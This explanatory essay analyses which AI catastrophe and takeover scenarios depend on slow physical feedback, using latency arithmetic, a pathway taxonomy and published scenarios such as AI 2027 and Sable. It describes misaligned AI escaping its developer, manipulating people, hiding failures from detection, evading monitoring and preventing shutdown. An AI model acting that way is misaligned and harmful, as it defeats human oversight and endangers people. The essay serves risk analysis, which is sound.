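# Which AI catastrophe scenarios depend on slow physical-world feedback, and which do not

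## What is a physical feedback loop, and why would it limit an AI?

A physical feedback loop is a cycle of acting on the world, waiting for the result and using it to choose the next action. The waiting time in one round of the cycle is its latency. When an AI system compiles a program, the compiler (the tool that turns code into something a machine can run) returns detailed error messages in milliseconds. When the same system hires a contractor to order a protein from a laboratory, it has to wait far longer while people make the protein and ship it. Quinn (2026), in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, uses this comparison to explain why many people readily believe that AI will replace office workers and overwhelm computer security, but cannot picture it transforming biology, robotics or most other work done away from a laptop.

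The difference matters for research on AI catastrophe, much of which concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Many researchers worry most about a takeover, in which AI systems gain irreversible control over humanity's future. Some imagined takeovers happen entirely through computers and networks. Others require work in a laboratory or factory, or the agreement of many people, and a system that thinks a thousand times faster than a person can't make cells divide or concrete set any sooner just by thinking faster. If these delays are long and unavoidable, people may have time to notice what is happening and stop it, but they may not if a capable enough system can get around the delays.

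### Where the waiting comes from

The delays come from experiments, from manufacture and from people.

Experiments are necessary when existing records do not settle a question. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026), an essay from Los Alamos National Laboratory, assumes that AI does nearly all computer-based scientific work better, faster and more cheaply than people, and asks what would still limit science. One limit is that "an unmade measurement is unavailable to a model." Particle accelerators have limited hours of beam time, telescopes have full schedules, and someone may have to prepare a specimen and pass a safety review before an instrument can run. Biological experiments also depend on how fast cells grow and tumours progress, which faster analysis does not change. One biomedical researcher surveyed for *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration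 through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) had measured an effect three months after an intervention, a wait that a more capable researcher or AI could not shorten.

Manufacture takes time even when the science is complete. Bob McGrew, a former research chief at OpenAI who now runs an industrial start-up, made this point in a podcast interview summarised in a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026). In his example, an AI might be able to design a Dyson sphere, a vast array of solar collectors around a star, but it would still need bulldozers to clear the ground for a data centre or to build a bulldozer factory. The research organisation Forethought expects AI to automate physical work later and more slowly than mental work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency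 at least once a year, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years. Data on physical tasks also costs more to collect than documents and screen recordings.

Social latency is the time spent waiting for people and institutions to decide, approve, adopt or respond. Hebenstreit and colleagues collected figures from medical research. Ethics approval takes between 50 and 138 days on average. One study put peer review, in which other scientists check a paper before a journal prints it, at 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each review. If AI helped every reviewer read a hundred times faster and nothing else changed, the author would save less than six hours out of 17 weeks, because the manuscript spends nearly all of that time waiting in a queue.

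Many projects face all of these delays at once. In a clinical trial, a company has to make the doses, patients need time to respond, and a regulator has to accept the results. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, points out that even if an AI designed the perfect drug candidate in seconds, the trials would still take years. Distinguishing the causes of delay is still useful because they don't affect everyone equally. An ethics committee delays only the people who apply to it, while a cell culture grows no faster for a criminal than for a university.

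Some fields involve almost none of this waiting. In pure mathematics and parts of computer science, an AI can propose an answer, test it and use the result to make the next proposal without leaving the computer. DeBardeleben gives the example of the degree–diameter problem, which asks how large a network can be when there are limits on the number of links at each point and the number of steps between any two points. Mathematicians keep a public table of the best known answers for 126 versions of the problem. Between January and 7 October 2026, the table's log listed 192 new records across 80 of those versions. The older entries in the log are incomplete, and DeBardeleben does not treat the count as proof that AI caused the rise. In October 2026, OpenAI also released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced from about 4,000 open problems. An average result took the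 equivalent of roughly three hours of computation by the company's ChatGPT Pro service.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) concludes that AI may speed up different disciplines at different rates, depending on how much of the delay in checking results each can remove. Even in mathematics some delay remains, because other mathematicians still have to review, correct and absorb those 722 manuscripts. DeBardeleben thinks this has become the slow part of the work.

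### The arithmetic of faster thinking

A short formula shows what these delays do to a fast thinker. Suppose a project takes C years of thinking and E years of waiting, and suppose an AI does the thinking s times faster than people do. The project then takes

C/s + E

years. Take a ten-year project with seven years of thinking and three of waiting, so that C = 7 and E = 3. If the AI thinks a hundred times faster, the seven years shrink to 0.07 and the project takes 3.07 years. If it thinks a million times faster, the project still takes slightly more than three. No value of s brings the total below E.

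If thinking is a hundred times faster and the waiting also falls tenfold, from 3 years to 0.3, the project takes 0.07 + 0.3 = 0.37 years, or about four and a half months.

| Speed-up in thinking (s) | Total years if the waiting stays at 3 years | Total years if the waiting falls to 0.3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.07 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 3.007 | 0.307 |

Increasing the speed-up in thinking from a hundredfold to a thousandfold saves about 23 days (middle column), while the cut in waiting saves 2.7 years at a hundredfold speed-up (hundredfold row). Once thinking is fast, nearly all the remaining time is waiting, so a system trying to finish sooner would gain most by reducing the wait.

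Computer engineers know this reasoning as Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967. If only a share p of a job can run on many processors at once, then N processors speed up the whole job by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/N). That factor never exceeds 1/(1 − p), however large N is. In the example above, p is 0.7, so the limit is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Liang applies the law to people working with AI agents and treats the decisions that need human judgement as the part that nobody can speed up. In Liang's account, physical waits are a separate, additional delay.

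Liang also mentions a counterpoint, Gustafson's law (1988), which holds that extra processors can do more work in the same time even when they cannot finish one fixed job sooner. An AI with access to a thousand laboratories could run a thousand three-year experiments at once. It would learn far more in three years than a human team could, but it would still wait three years for the first result. Parallel work therefore helps a great deal when the experiments are independent, but much less when each one depends on the previous result.

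Hebenstreit and colleagues use nearly the same formula for medical research, but they divide the physical work into a part that better machines can speed up and a part whose length is fixed by biology. Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of mental work, 9 months of laboratory work that robots could speed up and 3 months of biological waiting. Speeding up the mental work a hundredfold shortens the project to 12.2 months. Adding robots that do the laboratory work 25 times faster shortens it to 3.6 months. The biological wait still takes 3 months, so its share of the project rises from 8% to 83%.

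E is hard to estimate in practice. Eight senior biomedical researchers told Hebenstreit and colleagues that their own projects had lasted 72 months on average and that mental tasks had filled about 73% of that time, which is close to the 70% in the example above. But the survey counted every task except running the experiment as mental, including ethics approval and publication, so some of the 73% is social latency. With today's institutions, faster thinking alone would therefore shorten less than 73% of the work.

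The formula also treats C and E as independent. Hardly anyone disputes that waiting would limit an AI if E were fixed, but people disagree about whether it is. E is roughly the number of rounds in a feedback loop multiplied by the latency of each round. If the three years consist of twelve three-month rounds, a system that chose its experiments so well that it needed only two rounds would finish the waiting in six months, with no change in the biology. Quinn recalls an extreme position from older debates about AI, on which only seconds might separate the first generally capable AI from "grey goo", a hypothetical swarm of self-copying machines that consumes everything around it. That forecast assumed that the AI would improve itself until it could get nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules) right at the first attempt, with no stage that required long trial and error.

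Very few people have tried to work out E for any particular technology. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that forecasters have thought hard about how good AI systems might become, but much less about how hard it would be to develop the technologies they expect from those systems. The group proposes choosing one technology, stating the number of AI workers, their speed and the equipment they control, and then estimating the time or resources they would need to develop it. It could name only one public example of such a study, on energy production.

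### Years of progress per year

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, has proposed a way to measure the disagreement. Forecasters call the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to something far beyond it "takeoff". Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined the speed of takeoff as the time between artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most of what human minds can do, and superintelligence. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, finds both terms too vague and looks at physical technology instead. Her baseline is the average pace at which scientists and engineers have advanced fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft over the last 20 years or so. She then supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all of the intellectual work in those fields, and asks how many years of progress, at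 the old human pace, they will make in each calendar year after that.

The date is only illustrative, and Cotra notes that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect automated science to arrive later. Other forecasters have used world economic output as their measure. A footnote in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter that carried Cotra's essay, explains that the essay tracks physical technology because a graph of the AI systems' own abilities would climb smoothly throughout and would show less clearly how a takeoff feels to people outside the AI companies.

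The formula can be converted to this measure. If a field's typical project takes ten years, and thinking a hundred times faster cuts that to 3.07 years, the field makes about 3.3 years of progress per calendar year. If waiting is also cut tenfold, it makes about 27. To make a century of progress in a year, the field would have to finish the ten-year project in about five weeks. Even if thinking took no time, the project's three years of waiting would have to shrink at least thirtyfold.

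Cotra describes three views of what will happen.

On the fast takeoff view, AI that fully automates AI research sets off a self-reinforcing cycle and becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly changes. The AI then needs only months, weeks or even days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology or the emulation of whole human brains on computers.

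People who hold the slow takeoff view also expect AI to improve AI at an accelerating rate, but they think this cycle starts only once machines have automated the physical side of AI production too. That automation would also bring AI much closer to not needing human workers. On this view, progress is more gradual, and the physical world changes visibly before science is fully automated. Even this "slow" takeoff would make the world unrecognisable within years of that point.

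The remaining view is that there will be no takeoff. Cotra says most people who doubt that AI threatens human survival hold this view. They expect automated research to speed up progress modestly, or perhaps only to maintain a pace that would otherwise have slowed. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan similarly predicts that even fully automating the tasks in most mental jobs will bring no sudden change, because people will still do the essential, hard-to-specify work between the tasks. His precedent is software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet those companies release software only moderately faster and the benefit to users remains unclear. Narayanan welcomes the human bottleneck, which he considers essential for people to stay in control.

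Cotra thinks several larger disputes depend on this number. If a six-month lead in AI gives a country a lead of centuries in weapons, that country can probably impose its will on the rest. If misaligned AI systems could easily create a devastating plague and the machines they need to survive without people, they could drive humanity extinct. These examples all involve new physical technology, which is what the yardstick measures. A takeover that used only existing computers, networks and weapons could happen in a year when physical technology advanced at its ordinary pace.

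## How can catastrophe scenarios be sorted by what they need from the physical world?

People who argue that AI could cause a catastrophe often tell a story about it, and it is hard to tell from a story which steps would take an afternoon and which would take years. Some leave the physical steps out. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, observes that arguments for a sudden takeover typically don't spell out a concrete physical route, and treat catastrophe as the default result of creating a superintelligence. Five questions, put to each step of a scenario, show how far it depends on slow physical feedback:

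1. Does it need facts that nobody has?
2. Does it need new objects?
3. Whose hands does it need?
4. How many rounds must run one after another, and how long is each?
5. Would anyone notice a failed round?

An AI can look up a published fact in seconds. If a government keeps the fact secret, or only a few technicians have the skill to carry out a procedure, the AI might still get what it needs without new science, by stealing the file or hiring a technician. If nobody has the knowledge, someone has to run at least one experiment, unless the AI can deduce the answer from existing data.

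When a scenario needs physical objects, their quantity matters as much as their novelty. A supplier can mail a vial of protein, but producing a million robots requires building factories first.

A step in a scenario may need no physical work, or it may need machines that an AI can operate over a network, or people, who may or may not know what they are helping with. The physical work of keeping the AI running also counts. An AI that could carry out an attack without human help would still depend on people if it needed technicians to replace failed power supplies.

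The question about rounds gives the waiting time, E, in the formula for faster thinking. If a plan has several stages that each depend on the one before, and stage i takes nᵢ rounds of latency Lᵢ, then

E = n₁L₁ + n₂L₂ + n₃L₃ + …

Experiments that run side by side count as one round. Better reasoning might reduce the number of rounds in a stage, and automation can shorten some latencies.

The more likely people are to notice a failed attempt, the fewer attempts an AI can make before it is discovered. Suppose each failure has a probability q of attracting attention, independently of the others. The probability that k failures all go unnoticed is (1 − q)ᵏ. With q at 1%, ten failures stay hidden about 90% of the time, a hundred about 37% of the time, and a thousand about once in 23,000 cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, uses similar reasoning in *AGI Ruin* (2022). His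 example is an AI whose makers use it to destroy the world's graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, so that nobody else can build a dangerous system. He argues that they would not get a thousand failed tries, because people would notice. The same limit would apply to a hostile AI. Real failures are not independent, though, because one discovery would make people look harder for others, and a system that was nearly caught might learn to hide better. People may also notice something without understanding it or acting on it.

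### Six pathways

The answers to these questions define six pathways. A software-only pathway needs only existing computers and networks. An existing-equipment pathway uses machines that people have already built, such as weapons or power grids. In one scenario from RAND, an American research organisation, an AI controls robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies. A human-mediated pathway works through people whom an AI persuades, pays or threatens, or who willingly delegate decisions to it.

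The other three pathways involve making things. A known-science pathway uses established methods to make something physical. A build-out pathway needs many new robots, factories or power plants. A new-science pathway needs facts nobody has discovered yet.

| Pathway | Facts nobody has? | New objects? | Whose hands? | Rounds and latency | Would anyone notice a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software-only | None about the physical world | None | None beyond the staff who already run the computers | Often many; milliseconds to weeks | Only someone monitoring the computers |
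| Existing-equipment | None | None | Machines within reach of a network, or their operators | Few; seconds to days | Usually, because operators see the machine misbehave |
| Human-mediated | None | None | People, whether or not they know the purpose | Several; hours to years | Sometimes, if a person refuses and reports it |
| Known-science | None | A small quantity | Laboratory staff, contractors or laboratory robots | Several; days to months | Often not, because experiments fail all the time |
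| Build-out | Few or none | A very large quantity | Construction and factory workers, later robots | Successive rounds of construction; months to years | Yes, though people may take it for an ordinary business setback |
| New-science | Yes | Samples, instruments and prototypes | Laboratory staff or robots | Number unknown; under a second to years | Depends on where the experiments take place |

The latencies are rough judgements, and the new-science row is the hardest to fill in. A chemical reaction can finish in a fraction of a second, but a study of tumour growth takes months, and nobody knows how many experiments an undiscovered technology will require.

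The rows are ordered roughly by how much they need from the physical world, from least to most. This is not the same as ordering them by speed, because persuading an institution can take longer than making something in a laboratory. Ethics approval for a medical study, for example, can take longer than the study itself.

The pathways describe steps, and a project can move from one pathway to another as it grows. An AI that ordered a few grams of a known chemical would be following a known-science pathway. If it needed a hundred million tonnes, the project would become a build-out. The science would be no harder, but the AI would need chemical plants, fuel to run them and some explanation for why it was building them.

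### Three end states

How much a scenario needs from the physical world also depends on where it is supposed to end.

Mass harm requires the least from the physical world. Chin gives several million deaths and severe disruption of the global political and social order as examples of a catastrophe. An AI could cause either one even if it did not survive.

Lasting loss of human control is a takeover that people cannot reverse. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses "loss of control" more broadly, for situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. An incident that engineers ended after two days could meet that definition without being a takeover.

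The end state that requires the most from the physical world is human extinction that the AI survives. The AI would have to be self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and machinery could maintain and copy themselves if every human died.

The physical requirements of an engineered pandemic depend on the outcome. For mass harm, an AI would need a dangerous pathogen and a way to release it. For lasting control, it would also need the survivors to obey it or depend on it. To cause extinction, it would have to reach everyone, which is very hard. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer calculates that even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. While the AI hunted for survivors, it would also need machines to generate its electricity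 and repair its computers, because the people who did those jobs would be dead.

Taking control may require far less killing than causing extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies threats to human survival, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and led the country to surrender. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to cause extinction. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy the country, so an AI would need weapons, or people willing to enforce its orders, to make a comparable threat. It would also have to keep control, which Germany lost after five years.

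Few of the abilities that people list as necessary for a takeover involve making anything. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that today's AI systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, an AI that could do so would have to be much better at planning over long periods without help, hide its actions, evade monitoring, gain access to systems that act on the real world and prevent anyone from shutting it down. Only the access to real-world systems is physical, and the ones that already exist might be enough. This list comes from a news article and doesn't establish whether those abilities would be sufficient, but it shows why a shortage of robots would not rule out a takeover.

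In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) assume for their analysis that a superintelligence could gain complete power over humanity without that being a catastrophe in itself. The catastrophe comes when the superintelligence uses that power to do something catastrophic, such as killing everyone. They acknowledge that others may contest this assumption. Anyone who adopts it will date the catastrophe later, possibly by years, than someone who counts irreversible loss of control as the catastrophe.

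### Four published scenarios

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a tiny factory for molecular machines, which multiply using sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. The scenario requires undiscovered facts about protein design, very few goods from suppliers and one unwitting helper. If the first design works, the AI needs only one round of ordering and delivery, and there is no failure for anyone to notice. The machines need no human infrastructure, so all three end states arrive together. Yudkowsky calls the scenario a lower bound on what a sufficiently powerful AI could do.

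The "race" ending of AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is much slower. An AI gains influence over the US government through ordinary lobbying and excellent advice. Governments and investors then build the factories it designs, which make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Everyone can see the factories, but most people welcome them. In mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors. The AI needs human cooperation but hardly any new equipment to take control, whereas causing extinction also takes new weapons, huge numbers of robots and years of construction.

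Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (retold chapter by chapter in SuperSummary's study guide of the same name) follows a fictional AI called Sable. Sable steals a copy of itself from its developer, acquires money and computers, and manipulates people into helping it. It then designs a virus that gives people cancer, and robots replace the workers who die. Three years after leaving the developer's laboratory, Sable works out how to redesign its own mind and then develops nanotechnology in about a week. The scenario requires new facts for both the virus and the nanotechnology, along with many robots and a great deal of unwitting human help. People notice the epidemic but blame a researcher.

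*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a gradual handover with no attack. Businesses pass their correspondence to AI in 2026, and robots become common from 2027. Some countries later give robots legal rights and let AI systems hold office. From 2030 robots take over nearly all paid work, and solar panels and machinery gradually replace farmland until most people starve. This scenario needs enormous numbers of better robots, and it needs people to willingly hand over one decision after another. It advances through purchases, elections and changes in the law, which can take months or years. These changes are visible to everyone, but few of them look like failures at the time.

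All four scenarios combine pathways. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story uses a human helper, new science and then a build-out by molecular machines. Sable uses all six pathways if its takeover of server farms counts as using existing equipment. The speed of a combined scenario depends mainly on the slowest step that has no quicker substitute. For example, an AI that could hire a thousand people would not have to wait for a thousand robots.

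Barrett and Baum show how to draw these chains as a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work out how a complex system such as a nuclear power station might fail. It joins conditions with "AND" when an outcome needs all of them and "OR" when any one would do. At the top of their tree are six conditions that must all hold for a superintelligence to cause a catastrophe. Three concern its power: such a system is possible, people create the AI that grows into it, and attempts to contain it fail. The other three concern its behaviour: its designers fail to give it safe goals, it does not make its goals safe by itself, and nothing deters it.

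Barrett and Baum treat each condition only as true or false, but their diagram could also show how long each one takes to meet. If every step is necessary and each must wait for the one before, the total is the sum of their times. If the necessary steps can run in parallel, the total is the time of the longest step. If any one of several routes would be enough, the total is the time of the shortest route. A single estimate of how long a takeover would take can therefore mislead, because adding an alternative route can shorten the total and adding a necessary step can lengthen it.

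In AI 2027, the fictional company starts using the decisive AI model, Agent-5, in November 2027, and by the end of December people have probably lost their last plausible chance of keeping control. Extinction follows in mid-2030, about two and a half years later. If Agent-5 could persuade officials instantly, it would save at most two months. If the robots took ten more years to build, extinction would come about ten years later, but people would lose control on the same date. In a shorter version of AI 2027, extinction explicitly depends on robots, because the AI releases its bioweapon only after enough of them exist. These dates come from a story, and in the full version the AI also waits longer than it has to because more power makes success more certain, so the two and a half years are not an estimate of the minimum.

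The slowest step for Sable, the AI in the book's scenario, is understanding its own mind, which it does well after it has robots and laboratories. Its molecular experiments then take only a week because they are tiny and run in parallel. A reader who finds that week absurd can reject the book's ending and still accept many of the earlier events, including an epidemic that kills 10% of humanity within six months of its outbreak. Evidence that nanotechnology needs decades of laboratory work would weaken the case for this route to extinction but would hardly affect the case for mass harm.

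In the *Resources for Part II* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that their scenario is not a prediction, that any one detailed path is unlikely, and that many paths lead to the same outcome. They therefore would not regard a slow step in the scenario as a refutation. This is a reasonable reply to an objection about one virus or one factory, because an AI might use another, but not to an objection about a requirement that every path shares. However an AI killed everyone, it could not survive for long without some replacement for the people who maintain its power and hardware.

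*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, separates obstacles to better AI, such as limited computing power, from obstacles to automation, such as regulation and the time needed to build factories. A delay in building robots might therefore hold back the automated economy while AI research continued at full speed. But if better AI came to depend on new chip factories, slow construction would hold back research too.

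A sudden catastrophe can also follow a long buildup. Chin's historical parallel for gradual loss of control is the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within half an hour, briefly erasing almost a trillion dollars. The shift to automated trading that made the crash possible had taken years. Measuring only the half hour leaves out the years in which regulators could have limited automated trading.

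### How other classifications compare

Critch and Tsimerman sort scenarios by who intends to kill. They first separate deaths that nobody intended, then divide the rest by whether the intention belongs to a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. Each scenario goes into the first category that fits, so the five categories cover every case without overlapping. This comes closest to sorting by who does the physical work, but that can be someone other than the party that intends to kill. In their story of an AI that intends to kill, advanced AI systems at first run companies through human employees, who carry out instructions that robots could follow if the law allowed it. A narrower AI later gets hold of one of these systems by bribing a worker.

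The categories don't directly cover facts, objects, rounds or detection, but the stories include useful details about all four. In the story about institutions, a robotics company makes a bioweapon from publicly available information, using robots to build laboratory equipment quickly and avoid detection. This pathway relies on known science but needs no human laboratory staff. In the story about individuals, terrorists rehearse a worldwide attack in simulations until they have removed the likely points of failure, and then carry it out. Simulation replaces many visible rounds with invisible ones, so the plot works only if the simulation is accurate enough. Two scenarios in the same category could therefore differ greatly in speed. The story of the murderous AI also passes through two end states in order. The AI systems first win control in a war, and they exterminate the remaining people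 only after privately building a robot economy.

Chin compares six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. For each, Chin records seven properties, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether humans, AI or both cause it ("entity"), whether one agent or several are involved, and whether events follow a straight line or feed back on one another ("linearity"). Entity partly shows who does the physical work. Linearity covers whether there is feedback, but not how many rounds there are or how long they last.

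None of the seven properties covers materials, waiting time or the chance of detection, so biological weapons and cyberattacks look almost the same in Chin's summary. Both are intentional, result from a capable AI, involve a single agent and follow a linear path. The only difference is who acts, listed as humans for biological weapons and as variable for cyberattacks. Yet Chin notes that a cyberattack can take place entirely in the digital world, while the pathway for a biological weapon includes producing and releasing an organism. Chin also cites earlier frameworks that record the timeframe of a harm or its "high velocity", but does not include speed among the seven properties. Leaving it out is reasonable for a paper that aims to match each kind of risk with safety measures, but it means the table does not distinguish a disaster that takes an hour from one that takes a decade.

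RAND came closer to the physical questions in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

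Vermeer and colleagues found no plausible way for nuclear war to cause human extinction. Vermeer explains that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus nuclear warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

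The team was less sure about pathogens. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out. Vermeer's own article goes somewhat further. It calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat and suggests that a combination of pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so an AI would have to find and kill them by other means.

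Heating the planet was the clearest threat. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, but industry can already make far more powerful greenhouse gases that last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the weight of plastic people produce each year, could make the Earth uninhabitable. The report called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of the team's hypothesis, though it was unclear how AI would be instrumental. The science is known, so this is a build-out pathway. An AI would have to hide an enormous chemical industry from international monitoring.

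RAND's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction in any of these ways: the objective of doing so, control of key physical systems that connect to computers, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. It would need the last because it would have to kill survivors after society had collapsed, when the power stations and data centres it depends on today would almost certainly have shut down. These requirements cover hands and detection well. The scenarios also cover objects and, to some extent, missing facts, since the AI has to design a pathogen. But the four requirements don't address how many rounds of physical feedback the AI would need or how long each would take.

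The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND gave no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods and overlooked the easier route of taking control first. A commenter on the group's article replied that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question. Both points are fair. The calculations about warheads and survivors are good evidence that killing everyone quickly would be difficult, but they are little help in judging whether an AI could take control, which might not require killing many people.

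## Can AI improve itself without waiting for the physical world?

In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI at an accelerating rate on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Every pathway to catastrophe is easier for a more capable system, so it matters whether AI could become far more capable without waiting for a factory or a laboratory. If it could, the whole process might happen inside existing data centres, and people outside the company developing the AI might see little of it.

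Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes how AI could repeatedly improve itself. First, a company trains an AI that can do every task in AI research, from choosing a question to testing the answer. Training a leading model takes far more computing power ("compute") than running one copy of it, so the company can then use the training chips to run many copies. Forethought estimated that the chips could run probably hundreds of thousands of copies for the models of early 2025, and expected many millions within a few years. The copies look for better software, which includes training methods, data and the programs that let a model use tools. Better software lets the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, which then look for further improvements.

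With human researchers, AI software has doubled in efficiency about every six months. Forethought's rough guess is that the extra researchers would cut this to a month or two. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the pair finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. The pace stays steady if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

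Forethought expresses this with a number, r, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. One more doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one. The workforce has also doubled, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

When r is above 1, this factor is below 1, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take a month.

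| r | Days for each of the first five doublings | Total days for a 32-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | 74 |

With r at 3, the formula gives infinite progress after about 82 days. But r would fall as software approached the limit of what the chips could do, and nobody knows how far away that limit is. Forethought doubts that the limit is just above human ability, partly because training the first automated researchers will probably take far more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood.

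In the top row of the table, where r is 0.7, there is no explosion, but software still improves about thirtyfold in ten months. Forethought compares this, very roughly, with what leading systems now gain in a year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. The AI would already be able to do all AI research when it made this gain.

### Is r above 1?

Historical evidence puts r near the dividing line. Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition gave a central estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought raised its best guess to between 1 and 4 to account for gains that these studies missed, such as new abilities. It then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers in all these fields had been getting more compute every year,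 which would not happen in a software intelligence explosion.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, replaces the single r with two, one for capability and one for efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research it gets from each unit of compute on those tasks. A model with one measure of research effort implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible. In his model, both values of r have to exceed 1. If only efficiency improved, the tasks left to humans would delay the rest, and if only capability improved, the company would have to spread the same compute over more and more tasks.

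Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. That figure depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. No simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produces an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth do. The model counts the compute that runs the automated researchers but not the compute they need for experiments, so the 49% assumes that experiments never slow them down.

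Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop already sustains itself. They measure progress in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. On their rough calculation, the loop sustains itself only if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude, which comes to about 9% a point over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

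### Experiments need chips

A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to find out whether the method works. This feedback takes time, even though the whole experiment runs inside a data centre. In the formula C/s + E, the time spent on experiments is part of E, the waiting that faster thinking does not shorten.

How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how far firms shift from one input to another when relative prices change. If σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and a laboratory can make up for scarce compute by adding researchers. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers without adding compute eventually yields almost no further progress.

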